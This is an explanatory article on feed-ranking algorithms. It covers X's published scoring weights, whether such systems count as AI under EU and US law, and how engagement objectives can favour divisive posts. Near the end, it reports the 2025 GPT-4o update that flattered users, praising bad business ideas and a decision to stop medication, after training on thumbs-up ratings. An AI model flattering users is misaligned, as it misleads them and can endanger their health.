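# Recommendation algorithms: whether they are AI, and how their objectives produce social harm

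## How a recommendation algorithm decides what you see

A recommender system is software that selects items, such as posts, videos or products, and ranks them for a particular user. Online shops were suggesting books and records this way in the 1990s. Social networks followed. Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, and Twitter, which had sorted posts only by time, began ranking them in 2016. Recommender systems now select what appears on the opening screen of most large social networks, video sites and shops. In everyday speech, "the algorithm" usually means one of these systems.

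Recommendation algorithms have become a subject of political argument and lawsuits. Much of the argument is about division. Critics suspect that a feed built to hold people's attention will favour posts that set social and political groups against each other, even if nobody at the company intended this. To judge whether they are right, readers need to know something about how a feed works, in particular what the software predicts and which numbers the company's staff choose.

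The simplest kind of feed is chronological. It shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, without any prediction. Two people who follow the same accounts see the same posts in the same order, and either could explain why a post is there. A ranked feed orders posts by a score the software calculates separately for each user, and it usually mixes in posts from accounts the user has never followed. In 2023, X (called Twitter until July of that year) let users switch between the two using tabs labelled "Following" and "For You".

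Researchers often compare ranked feeds with the chronological feed, a useful baseline because it is simple and involves no prediction. When they write that a platform amplifies some kind of post, they generally mean that the ranked feed shows more of it than the chronological feed would. The baseline still favors accounts that post often, since an account that posts thirty times a day takes up thirty times as much space as one that posts once.

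### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

X is the best-documented case because the company has published much of the code behind its For You feed. Other platforms differ in the details, but most follow the same sequence of steps.

The software first gathers candidate posts. The documentation of X's public code repository (X, 2026) describes two main sources. A store named Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. A search component named Phoenix looks for posts from other accounts. It converts the user's characteristics and past behaviour into a list of numbers, converts each post into a list of the same length, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A high total marks a post as a likely match for that user. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August 2026 code, the combined pool holds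 a few thousand posts. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to take various actions on each remaining post, such as liking it, replying to it, reposting it, opening the author's profile, watching the video, muting the author or reporting the post. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, and its main input is the user's past likes, replies and shares. X's documentation of May 2026 lists fifteen such actions. JOPR counts about sixty separate predictions in the August code, some of which are quantities rather than probabilities, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

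Engagement means the user actions that a platform records, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. It includes these actions regardless of why someone took them, so a reply counts whether it thanks the author or insults them.

The software then combines the predictions into one score per post and adjusts the scores. JOPR gives the values for these adjustments in the August code. If one author has several posts in the pool, the highest-scoring post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, the one after that 43.75%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. The code can also lift one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed, to give new accounts some chance of an audience.

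The software filters the fifty highest-scoring posts again to remove spam, deleted posts and violent material, then shows the user thirty-five. The visibility rules are stricter for posts by authors the user does not follow, and JOPR found 26 checks that apply only to those posts. The same post can therefore be removed from one person's feed and appear in another's. The software adds advertisements last, and may reorder ordinary posts to keep the advertisements away from unsuitable ones.

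As the user scrolls, the platform records what they do and uses that record in two ways. The newest actions become part of the input the next time the software builds a feed, so the feed can change within a day without any change to the model. (X's software reuses a stored pool of scored posts for 180 seconds, so a feed there may hardly change within that time.) Over a longer period, engineers retrain the model on the accumulated records so that its predictions fit what people have done. Most of those records concern posts that the system selected, so the model learns much less about how people would have responded to the posts it left out.

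### The score

The central calculation is short:

score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

The symbol Σ means that the software does the multiplication for every action on its list and adds up the results. Actions the platform regards as good signs have positive weights, and actions such as blocking or reporting have negative ones.

The probability in each product comes from a model trained on data. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match past behaviour, so no employee of X writes down that a certain user enjoys posts about cycling. Legal definitions of artificial intelligence tend to depend on this kind of inference. The weight in each product comes from staff, who enter it in a configuration file. Engineers also call a neural network's internal numbers "weights", but the weights in the score are ordinary constants that a person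 can read and change in a minute.

Suppose the model makes the following predictions for one user and two posts. The probabilities are invented, but the weights are those X published in August 2026.

| Action | Weight | Probability, photograph | Contribution | Probability, question to readers | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.0500 | 4% | 0.0200 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.0500 | 4% | 0.2000 |
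| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.0200 | 0.1% | 0.0200 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.0234 | 0.01% | −0.0234 |
| **Score** | | | **0.0966** | | **0.2166** |

The question scores much higher than the photograph, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If the staff had given a reply the same weight as a like, 0.5, the photograph would have scored 0.0516 and the question 0.0366. The new weight would have put the photograph first without any change in the model's predictions.

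Engineers still tune the final weighted sum, though X's own description can obscure this. The company writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. That is a fair account of the model's inputs, since engineers no longer specify which properties of a post it should look for, but it does not apply to the final sum. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale had assumed that the sum was gone, then found it in the May 2026 code with 22 weighted actions.

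### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

A single report does not cancel out 468 likes, although that claim circulated after the August weights came out. The number 468 is only the ratio between the sizes of the two weights, which are −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like. JOPR notes that the code now includes a long comment explaining the mistake.

Each weight in the formula multiplies a prediction about one viewer, not a count of the likes or reports a post has received. In the example above, the model predicts a one-in-10,000 chance that this user will report the photograph, which lowers the score by 0.0234. A drop of about 4.7 percentage points in the chance of a like would lower it by the same amount. The report weight has to be large because reports are so rare. With a weight of −0.5, a one-in-10,000 chance would subtract 0.00005 and would almost never change the order of posts.

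The trade site Social Media Today, which lists the weights as points per action, adds that the penalties apply only to the viewer concerned and do not reduce a post's reach in general. That is true of the formula, but JOPR points out that a wave of coordinated reports could still have an effect in other ways, such as through retraining data or content moderation.

### What X has published, and when

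Twitter first released its ranking code in March 2023. Social Media Today listed the weights at the time as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. Watching at least half of a video had a weight of 0.005. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, cited a calculation by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, that a reply was worth 27 retweets, twice the ratio in that list. The most likely explanation is that Twitter halved the figure almost immediately. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that the file had already changed once since the release and that platforms often adjust such weights.

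X's 2023 recommendation system combined hundreds of hand-engineered features and separate services that different teams had built over a decade, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, the owner of X, promised on 10 January 2026 to release the new system's code within seven days and again every four weeks, and that X's engineers announced the release on 20 January. The new system uses one transformer, which X adapted from Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI, to predict what a user will do with a post instead of the next word of a text.

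*Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from Leibniz-HBI, a media research institute in Hamburg, expresses doubt that publishing only part of the code in January would bring clarity, and describes Grok's role in ranking as uncertain. A second large release on 15 May filled some gaps. It included a small trained version of the ranking model, so outsiders could run the whole process on their own machines, but its documentation gave the scoring formula without any numbers. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) dates the publication of the working weights to 13 August. That release also covered the filters for problematic content, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*.

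X has continued to change the numbers in its official repository, xai-org/x-algorithm. The most recent values come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an early December 2026 thread by Mick, a user who reviews each release with the help of an AI model. They are one outsider's reading, but they mostly agree with the August lists where the two overlap. The table compares them with the earlier figures. A dash means the relevant lists give no weight for that action.

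| Action | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost (retweet) | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply that the post's author engages with | 75 | – | – |
| Reply to a post by a mutual (each follows the other) | – | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 | −234 |

The absolute numbers are hard to compare across years because the list of actions and the model that produces the probabilities have both changed. Ratios within a column are safer to compare. A reply weighed 27 times as much as a like in 2023 and 10 times as much in August 2026. Copying a link, which suggests that the user means to send the post to someone, weighed 40 times as much as a like.

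X also changes the weights often. Mick records five successive values for "not interested" between August and December: −43.2, −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and −55.72. He also describes labels for posts that fish for replies, and these posts may already earn no points for the replies they get. In October Musk said that X was developing models to predict viewing time and completed reading more accurately, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Any study of X's feed therefore describes the feed as it was during the study, and a result from 2023 concerns a system that X has since replaced.

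X's published code shows how predictions are turned into a ranking, but outsiders cannot use it alone to calculate a particular post's score for a particular person. They would also need the full trained model and that person's history, and X publishes neither. Outsiders have to observe real feeds to find out which posts the system favours in practice.

### Video feeds and shops

Video feeds follow the same steps but weigh signals differently. On a service like TikTok, one clip fills the screen and plays automatically, so the user reveals something about every clip without pressing a button, by watching to the end, rewatching, or swiping away after two seconds. Viewing time therefore provides much of the information that comes from likes and replies on a text network, and whom the user follows matters less. X's ranking also uses viewing time but gives it little weight. In the August code,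 each predicted second added 0.004 to a post's score, so 125 predicted seconds added as much as a like predicted with 100% probability.

Online shops can predict a more definite event, a purchase. Many use patterns across customers to find candidate products (people who bought this tent also bought that stove), then rank those products by how likely the shopper is to click and to buy, sometimes also accounting for price or profit. Shops still use clicks partly because purchases are much rarer.

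### Why platforms use engagement

A social media company wants, roughly, for people to find its service worth returning to and for advertisers to pay to reach them. It is hard to measure how much a single post in the feed serves this intended purpose, so companies use engagement, which is easy to measure, as a proxy, or measurable stand-in. The system's objective, the quantity it is built to maximize, then becomes predicted engagement.

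Platforms optimize for engagement for practical reasons. Engagement data are plentiful, since a person who scrolls for ten minutes produces hundreds of observations without being asked anything. The data also arrive quickly. A click or a pause registers within seconds, whereas a user may take months to decide to quit the service, and by then nobody can tell which posts contributed to the decision. Engagement is also closely tied to income, because a user who stays longer sees more advertisements and provides more data for choosing the next ones.

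Engagement is an imperfect measure of value to the user. People finish videos they regret watching and reply to posts they wish they had never seen. Platforms collect some direct evidence of what users value through "not interested" buttons and surveys. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight Twitter gave to such negative feedback in 2023, but argued that more explicit controls would be far better. X's code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey, but few people answer surveys, while the platform can collect viewing-time data from everyone who scrolls past one.

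## Whether a ranking system counts as AI

Under nearly every technical and legal definition, the feeds of the largest platforms are artificial intelligence and a chronological feed is not. The hard cases are the simpler ranking methods in between, such as a hand-written formula or a small statistical model. People who disagree about these cases are often using different definitions, written for different purposes.

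### What people mean by "AI"

Researchers use "AI" primarily as the name of a field of study. John McCarthy and three colleagues named the field in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and it has since grown to include game playing, logical reasoning, translation, robotics and much else. Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them, is one branch of the field. A system is AI in this sense if it uses the field's methods. Predicting clicks from past clicks is routine machine learning, so a feed that relies on such predictions counts as AI. The boundary is loose because machine learning shares many of its methods with statistics.

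Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig organize their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, around the idea of an agent, which is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A rational agent chooses the action it expects to score best on some measure of success. A ranked feed fits this description well, since the software takes in a user's history and a pool of posts, then ranks the posts by predicted engagement. But almost any device can fit it. Russell and Norvig observe that one could call a pocket calculator an agent that chooses to display 4 after someone enters 2 + 2, but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They see AI as concerned with agents that face decisions of some difficulty.

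Lawmakers need a definition of AI that tells companies which products a law covers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted one in 2019 and revised it in 2023. The European Union's AI Act follows it closely (Poretschkin, 2026, *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*). Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, pursues explicit or implicit objectives, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Act includes recommendations in its examples of outputs.

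Congress passed the main definition of AI in US federal law, 15 U.S.C. 9401, at the end of 2020, borrowing the OECD's 2019 wording. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. It adds that AI systems perceive an environment, turn what they perceive into models by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options. Like the EU text, it names recommendations, but it does not name "content". It was written for software that predicts and recommends, and it fits a feed better than a chatbot.

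Everyday speech, by contrast, separates ranking systems from AI. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, "AI" has come to mean chatbots and image generators for most people, while the software that ranks a feed is "the algorithm". A person who says they never use AI may spend two hours a day on a ranked feed. People choose the word based on what a product looks like. X adapted its ranking model from the model behind a chatbot, but users can't see this on the screen.

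### The seven elements of the EU definition

The EU definition has the most detailed official commentary. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break Article 3(1) of the AI Act into seven elements and discuss each one. They allow an element to be present only while engineers are building a system, or only once it is in use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

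The system must be machine-based, as all software is, and operate with some autonomy. The Commission takes autonomy to mean that the system can produce an output that no human controls by hand or specifies exactly. No platform employee approves the order of a user's feed, so a feed-ranking system meets this requirement, as does almost all other software. Linklaters lawyers object in Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"* that most programs run by themselves once written. For example, they could type their article in Word without any help from Microsoft.

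Adaptiveness, the third element, is optional. The Act says a system "may" keep learning after deployment. In *How to Define an AI System under the AI Act*, Bellon, Capel and colleagues (2025) treat adaptiveness as an indicator and the other six elements as requirements. A platform that trained its ranking model once and then froze it would still be running an AI system.

A ranked feed easily meets the fourth requirement, which is that the system has an objective. The objective is explicit because engineers write a score into the code and the software sorts by it. An objective can also be implicit, and an observer then has to deduce it from the system's behavior or its training data. The Commission distinguishes both kinds from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind.

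Whether a ranking system counts as AI depends almost entirely on the fifth element, inference. In machine learning, inference usually means running a finished model on new data. The Commission reads the term in the Act more broadly and emphasizes the building phase, when a system derives a model from data or applies logic to knowledge that experts have encoded. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. That exclusion covers sorting posts by date, but not a model that has learned from millions of past clicks which posts a person will open. The Commission gives personalized content recommendations in search engines as a use of reinforcement learning, a form of learning by trial and error.

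The sixth element is an output of a suitable kind. The Act names recommendations as one such output, but a system that produces them is not necessarily AI, because both AI and non-AI systems can generate recommendations, according to paragraph 57 of the guidelines. The Commission associates AI with recommendations that draw on large amounts of data, adapt to users in real time and are highly personalized, and associates other software with fixed rules and limited data. It adds that a recommendation becomes a decision when the software applies it automatically. A social media feed arguably makes decisions in this sense, since it displays posts without anyone approving the selection.

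Finally, the output must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. A ranking system meets this condition because it sets the order of posts on a screen.

A chronological feed satisfies most of these elements, since it runs on a machine, operates unattended and changes what people see. It does not count as AI because it does not infer anything. The argument over borderline systems is therefore about how much a system has to learn from data before it counts as inferring.

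### The dispute over logistic regression

Logistic regression is an old statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. For clicks, the formula is:

probability of a click = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact about the user or the post, and each b is a number that training sets so that the probabilities fit past clicks. Suppose b₀ is −3, b₁ is 1.2 and applies if the user follows the author, and b₂ is 0.8 and applies if the post contains a video. A post with neither property has a 4.7% chance of a click. A video from an author the user follows has a 27% chance, because the sum in the exponent rises from −3 to −1.

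Platforms have long relied on logistic regression. *Ad Click Prediction* (2013), by McMahan and colleagues at Google, describes a logistic regression system for an advertising business that needed many billions of predictions a day. The code that Twitter released in 2023 used logistic regression to make a first, rough selection of posts, which a neural network then scored.

European lawmakers changed their minds several times about whether statistical methods such as logistic regression count as AI. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, included general statistical methods in an annex of AI techniques. Critics objected that the list would cover much conventional software. According to Poretschkin, a later compromise draft from the Council removed the annex but named logistic regression as a machine learning technique. The final Act names no techniques in its definition. Bertuzzi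 (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that the Commission's departments were still arguing over logistic regression, which banks use widely to score borrowers, when the Commission was about to publish its first guidelines in February 2025.

Paragraph 42 of the Commission's guidelines excludes some systems from the definition of AI, namely those that improve mathematical optimization and those that speed up or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission reasons that these systems can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and it suggests that many years of established use may be a sign of this.

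Many readers took the paragraph to exempt logistic regression altogether. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), reads the exemption as covering only tools that make other calculations run faster, such as a model that stands in for part of a weather simulation. On that reading, a logistic regression that helps decide who receives a benefit is still AI. The ICCL also points to a contradiction. Recital 12 describes the capacity to infer as going beyond basic data processing, so a system with that capacity cannot be basic. Poretschkin finds the same contradiction, and adds that fitting a regression is itself an optimization, like training any other machine learning model, and not a way to accelerate an optimization method.

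There is a reasonable case for not counting logistic regression as AI, because people choose the form of the equation and the facts that go into it, and the data only fill in the numbers. Anyone can read those numbers and see what each fact contributes, which is impossible with a large neural network. Poretschkin makes this argument precise with a five-level scale. At Level 0, people specify the whole rule. At Level 1, people fix the form of an equation and the data determine its numbers. At Level 2, the data also select among options that people have listed, such as which facts to use. At Level 3, the data build the rule itself, either explicitly as branches in a decision tree (3a) or implicitly through similarities between cases (3b). At Level 4, which includes neural networks, the software also learns its own way of describing the inputs. If paragraph 42 does exempt regression, the legal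 threshold lies above Level 1.

The exemption is hard to defend for click prediction. A credit scorecard may have a dozen coefficients, but a large click predictor can have millions, too many for anyone to read. Google's system also used L1 regularization, which discards facts that contribute little, and Poretschkin places that technique at Level 2. A method's age doesn't justify an exemption either, since researchers were building neural networks in the 1950s. The AI Act itself lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses. Banks commonly use logistic regression for credit scoring, so a blanket exemption would remove many of the systems the list seems intended to cover.

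Paragraph 49 also exempts systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". The Commission's examples include predicting a share price from its historical average and tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Excluding averages is sensible, but the reason given is odd because it depends on performance. A sophisticated model may do no better than an average when the data contain little to learn, in which case the same software would be AI for one data set and not for another.

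A better test would be whether data, rather than people, determined how the system treats different cases. A personalized click predictor would count as AI whatever method it uses, while an overall average would not, because it treats every case alike. This test would also include some very small models, but that would burden their owners little, because the Act imposes almost no duties on a system just for being AI.

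### Six ranking systems compared

Six ways of ranking posts show where the definitions of AI disagree. The first is a chronological feed, and the second is a list of this week's most-liked posts. The third is a formula that an engineer wrote by hand, such as likes plus twice the number of replies, divided by the post's age in hours. The fourth uses logistic regression to predict clicks.

The fifth is collaborative filtering, which recommends things that people with similar tastes have liked. Suppose Ana has liked posts 1, 2 and 3. Ben has liked those three and post 4, while Chloe has liked posts 1, 5 and 6. Ana shares three likes with Ben and one with Chloe, so the software recommends post 4 to her before post 5 or 6. The software needs no information about what the posts contain. A more powerful version uses past likes to learn a list of numbers for every user and every post, then compares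 the lists as X's Phoenix component does.

X's transformer of 2026 is the sixth.

| System | Uses methods of the AI research field | Useful to call an agent (Russell and Norvig) | OECD and EU definition | US statute | Everyday use | Level on Poretschkin's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Most liked this week | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
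| Hand-written formula | Rarely | Borderline | Probably not | Probably not | No | 0 |
| Logistic-regression click predictor | Yes | Yes | Disputed, but better read as yes | Yes | Rarely | 1 or 2 |
| Collaborative filtering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | 3b, or 4 with learned lists |
| X's transformer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | 4 |

The six entries are judgments, since no court has ruled on any of them. "Most liked this week" follows a fixed rule written by a programmer, which is to count the likes and then sort by the total. It may look as if it learns because its order changes as likes come in, but the rule stays the same.

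A hand-written formula is harder to classify. Recital 12 excludes rules that people alone have defined, but it includes logic- and knowledge-based systems. The Commission's example of these is early medical expert systems, whose rules came entirely from people. Data Protection Report, law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's blog, criticizes the guidelines because they seem to exempt "basic" human rules and cover complex ones without defining the boundary. A formula with three hundred terms might not count as basic, though one with three surely would.

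Real feeds mix these methods. On X, a trained neural network produces the probabilities that go into the final score, and staff set their weights by hand. The law looks at the system as a whole, including the neural network, even though the hand-weighted part alone is arguably no more AI than a spreadsheet. According to Data Protection Report, a system that combines a simple method with a more advanced one is unlikely to fall outside the definition.

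### Objections to calling a feed AI

A ranking system can be statistical and still count as AI, because the definitions contrast learning from data with following rules that people wrote, and statistics is a way of learning from data. A chatbot is statistical too, since its model learned by predicting the next piece of text. The common objection that a ranking system is only statistics is stronger for the simplest systems, such as those that just count likes, because if counting were AI, the term would exclude very little.

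None of the definitions requires understanding, so the objection that the software understands nothing does not rule out a ranking system. The software may well have no idea what a post means, or that two groups of people dislike each other, but Russell and Norvig's definition concerns what a system does, and the legal ones concern how it produces its outputs. Philosophers have argued about whether any computer program could understand language since at least 1980, when John Searle published his "Chinese room" thought experiment, but nobody has to settle that argument to regulate a program or study its effects. The objection is still a useful warning against saying that an algorithm "wants" users to be angry, which attributes to it a state of mind that a ranking formula does not need.

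A ranking system is also narrow. It can order posts, but it cannot write one or book a flight. Chess programs are just as narrow, and so is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The Linklaters lawyers in Conventus Law use AlphaFold as their example of something nobody would deny is AI. A narrow system can therefore still be AI, though narrowness does affect how much people can learn about other AI systems from the history of feeds.

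The complaint that "AI" is a scare word, used to make sorting software sound as menacing as science fiction, is true of some writers, but the companies use the word too. In June 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, published a post titled "How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram". Readers can test whether an argument about a feed depends on the word by replacing "AI" with a description, such as "software trained to predict what people will click on", and seeing whether the argument still holds.

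Part of the reluctance to call feeds AI comes from the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling something AI once it becomes routine. McCarthy is credited with saying that as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more. Reading printed text, planning a route and playing chess were all once central problems in AI research. Yet the Commission's guidelines exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions with hand-written rules, although such programs are a classic achievement of the field and a standard topic in its textbooks. Paragraph 42 also suggests that long use counts against a system, which comes close to writing the AI effect into law. The Linklaters lawyers in Conventus Law compare this suggestion to the idea that AI is "anything computers still can't do", which they call an unprincipled basis for a definition. Recommender systems have been in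 use since the 1990s, so a test based on length of use would count more heavily against them every year, regardless of how they worked.

### What the label changes in EU law

Calling a feed AI has fewer legal consequences than the argument might suggest. The European Commission states that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the EU AI Act, which regulates systems according to risk. The Act prohibits a few practices, imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems, and requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots and systems that make deepfakes.

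Social media feeds mostly fall outside the AI Act's high-risk list. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, but negotiators left them out of the final text. The list does include systems intended to influence an election or the way people vote. Whether a feed falls into this category depends on its intended purpose, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe as important to the classification. A company that built its feed to hold attention can say that it never intended to influence a vote, even if the feed does so. The rules for this list will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

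The EU regulates feeds mainly through the Digital Services Act, which applies to recommender systems whether or not they are AI. Whether a system counts as AI could therefore matter a great deal only for the prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act. These have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

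### When the ban on manipulation could reach a feed

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* sets out four conditions that must all hold. Someone must place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distorted behavior must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to a person or group. There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behavior and from the behavior to the harm.

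A platform could not avoid the ban by showing that it meant no harm. Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", the Commission says that it also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn good feedback. Critics say that something similar happens in feeds. Merely incidental manipulation is exempt if the company has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. What the company could have foreseen therefore matters, and a case against it would be stronger if its internal research had warned of harm and it had not acted.

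Such a case would most likely involve children. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation, again with the requirement of significant harm. In its guidelines, the Commission gives the example of a game that analyzes each child's behavior and gives personalized, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. It also mentions services that use similar reward schedules to keep young users dependent, which can lead to harms including eating disorders and self-harm. A video feed that learned to do this could fall under the ban. The Commission distinguishes such designs from the legitimate pursuit of engagement, which respects users' autonomy and does not lead to significant harm.

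A regulator would find it much harder to act against a feed that sets adults against each other. It would first have to show that choosing posts which provoke anger is a manipulative technique. The guidelines offer some support, since they describe manipulation as typically exploiting cognitive biases, but they also classify personalized recommendations as lawful persuasion when the algorithm is transparent and users have controls. The regulator would then need evidence that the feed caused people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. Proving harm may be the hardest part. The Commission mainly recognizes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and treats damage to society as something that may compound these. Colder feelings toward the other side's voters would probably not be enough, but violence against a minority would be if the regulator could show that the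 feed caused it.

The Commission also wants the prohibitions read narrowly, because they carry the highest fines. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold is high and that parts of it are highly subjective. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. The newest ban in Article 5, which took effect on 2 December 2026, concerns AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who did not consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

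### Was social media humanity's first contact with AI?

Outside the law, people usually call feeds AI to draw a lesson from them. The best-known example is "The A.I. Dilemma", a March 2023 talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the US advocacy group Center for Humane Technology. They described social media as humanity's first contact with AI and the new generative models as the second. Later that month, they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in a *New York Times* essay that humanity had lost the first encounter.

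They argue roughly that platforms gave fairly primitive AI a simple goal, to maximize engagement, and used it to select what billions of people saw. In their account, the results included addiction, polarization and damage to democracy, which nobody intended. By the time the public noticed, companies, politicians and the media all depended on the platforms, and it was too late to start again. Companies are now racing to release far more capable AI under similar commercial pressure. They conclude that society should expect worse harm and act before the new systems become just as entrenched.

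Harari developed the point in *Nexus* (2024) with the example of Facebook in Myanmar. Hatred of the Rohingya minority spread on the platform before and during the army's campaign against them in 2016 and 2017. People wrote the hateful posts, but software chose which posts to promote. In Harari's view, this makes a feed different from a printing press, which does not select what it prints.

"First" is an exaggeration. Before Facebook had a News Feed, spam filters learned from data, and banks used statistical models to judge borrowers and detect fraud. It is defensible to say that feeds were the first learning systems to choose much of what large populations read and watched. The argument also uses as a premise the claim that feeds caused polarization and damaged democracy. That is a causal claim, which needs much more support and which experiments can test.

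Even if the claim is right, the lesson applies to newer AI only if feeds resemble it in the respects that matter. One case for comparison is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them absurdly, and they posted examples in which it praised terrible business ideas and applauded a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

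OpenAI's explanation, published over the following days, described a problem familiar to people who work on feeds. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. People tend to approve of agreeable answers, and the new signal weakened another that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in the usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the test and trial results. It had used what users liked as a measure of what was good for them, and the measurements that might have revealed the problem also partly measured what users liked.

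Chatbot flattery, however, shows up in a single conversation, and a user can post a screenshot of it. A feed that favors hostile posts by a few percent looks normal to each user, and researchers need thousands of feeds to detect the pattern. OpenAI could also restore the previous version of its chatbot within about a day, and it had good reason to because the flattery embarrassed the company. A platform whose feed raises both engagement and hostility would lose money by going back. Developers can also train a chatbot directly on what to say and what to refuse because it composes its own replies, while a ranking system selects from what people have written, and those people adapt to whatever it rewards.

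Feeds are therefore good evidence that a company that trains or tunes software on users' reactions can get behavior that it did not intend and that its own metrics do not detect. The GPT-4o episode supports the same claim for chatbots, although it is a single case and OpenAI's own account is the main source for what went wrong. Feeds are much weaker evidence about whether people could lose control of AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, because ranking systems do not do this.

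## How an engagement score can favour divisive posts when nobody wants division

The "goal" of a feed can mean four things. The objective is what the software maximizes, which on X is the weighted sum of predicted actions. The intended purpose is what the company wants the feed to do for people, such as helping them follow the news. The commercial aim is to make money, mostly by selling advertising. The effects are what the feed does to its users and other people, whether or not anyone wanted them. Dividing people is almost certainly not the objective or the intended purpose of a feed, but it could still be a regular effect.

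The European Commission illustrates the difference between objective and intended purpose with an assistant that answers employees' questions from a set of company documents. Its objective is to answer accurately, with few failures. Its intended purpose might be to help one department do its work, and achieving that also depends on the quality of the documents, the instructions for use and how the assistant fits into the department's other processes. If the documents were out of date, the assistant could meet its objective and still be useless to the department.

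A ranked feed has two objectives in its code. Engineers train the model to predict users' actions accurately, whatever those actions are. The software then puts the posts with the highest scores first, and only this step makes the feed favour engagement. The same model could produce a much calmer feed if the software started with the posts least likely to draw a reply.

A company's commercial aim can conflict with its users' interests even when the company understands them well. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) shows that an ad-funded platform can profit from content that harms its users if the content also makes them stay longer. Subscriptions remove this incentive because harmful content lowers the price people will pay, except on platforms with network effects, where people stay because others are there.

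### Whether a regular side effect counts as an objective

The Commission also recognizes implicit objectives, which can arise from a system's interaction with its environment. If a feed has promoted hostile posts for years, an observer might deduce that promoting hostility is one of its implicit objectives.

The same behavior can also be described more simply. The feed promotes posts that draw replies, and hostile posts happen to draw them. If hostile posts stopped drawing replies, the ranking would drop them and promote whatever drew replies instead. An objective is something a system keeps moving toward when circumstances change, so hostility is a side effect here. This would be less clear if staff had given a positive weight to a button that people press only when they are angry.

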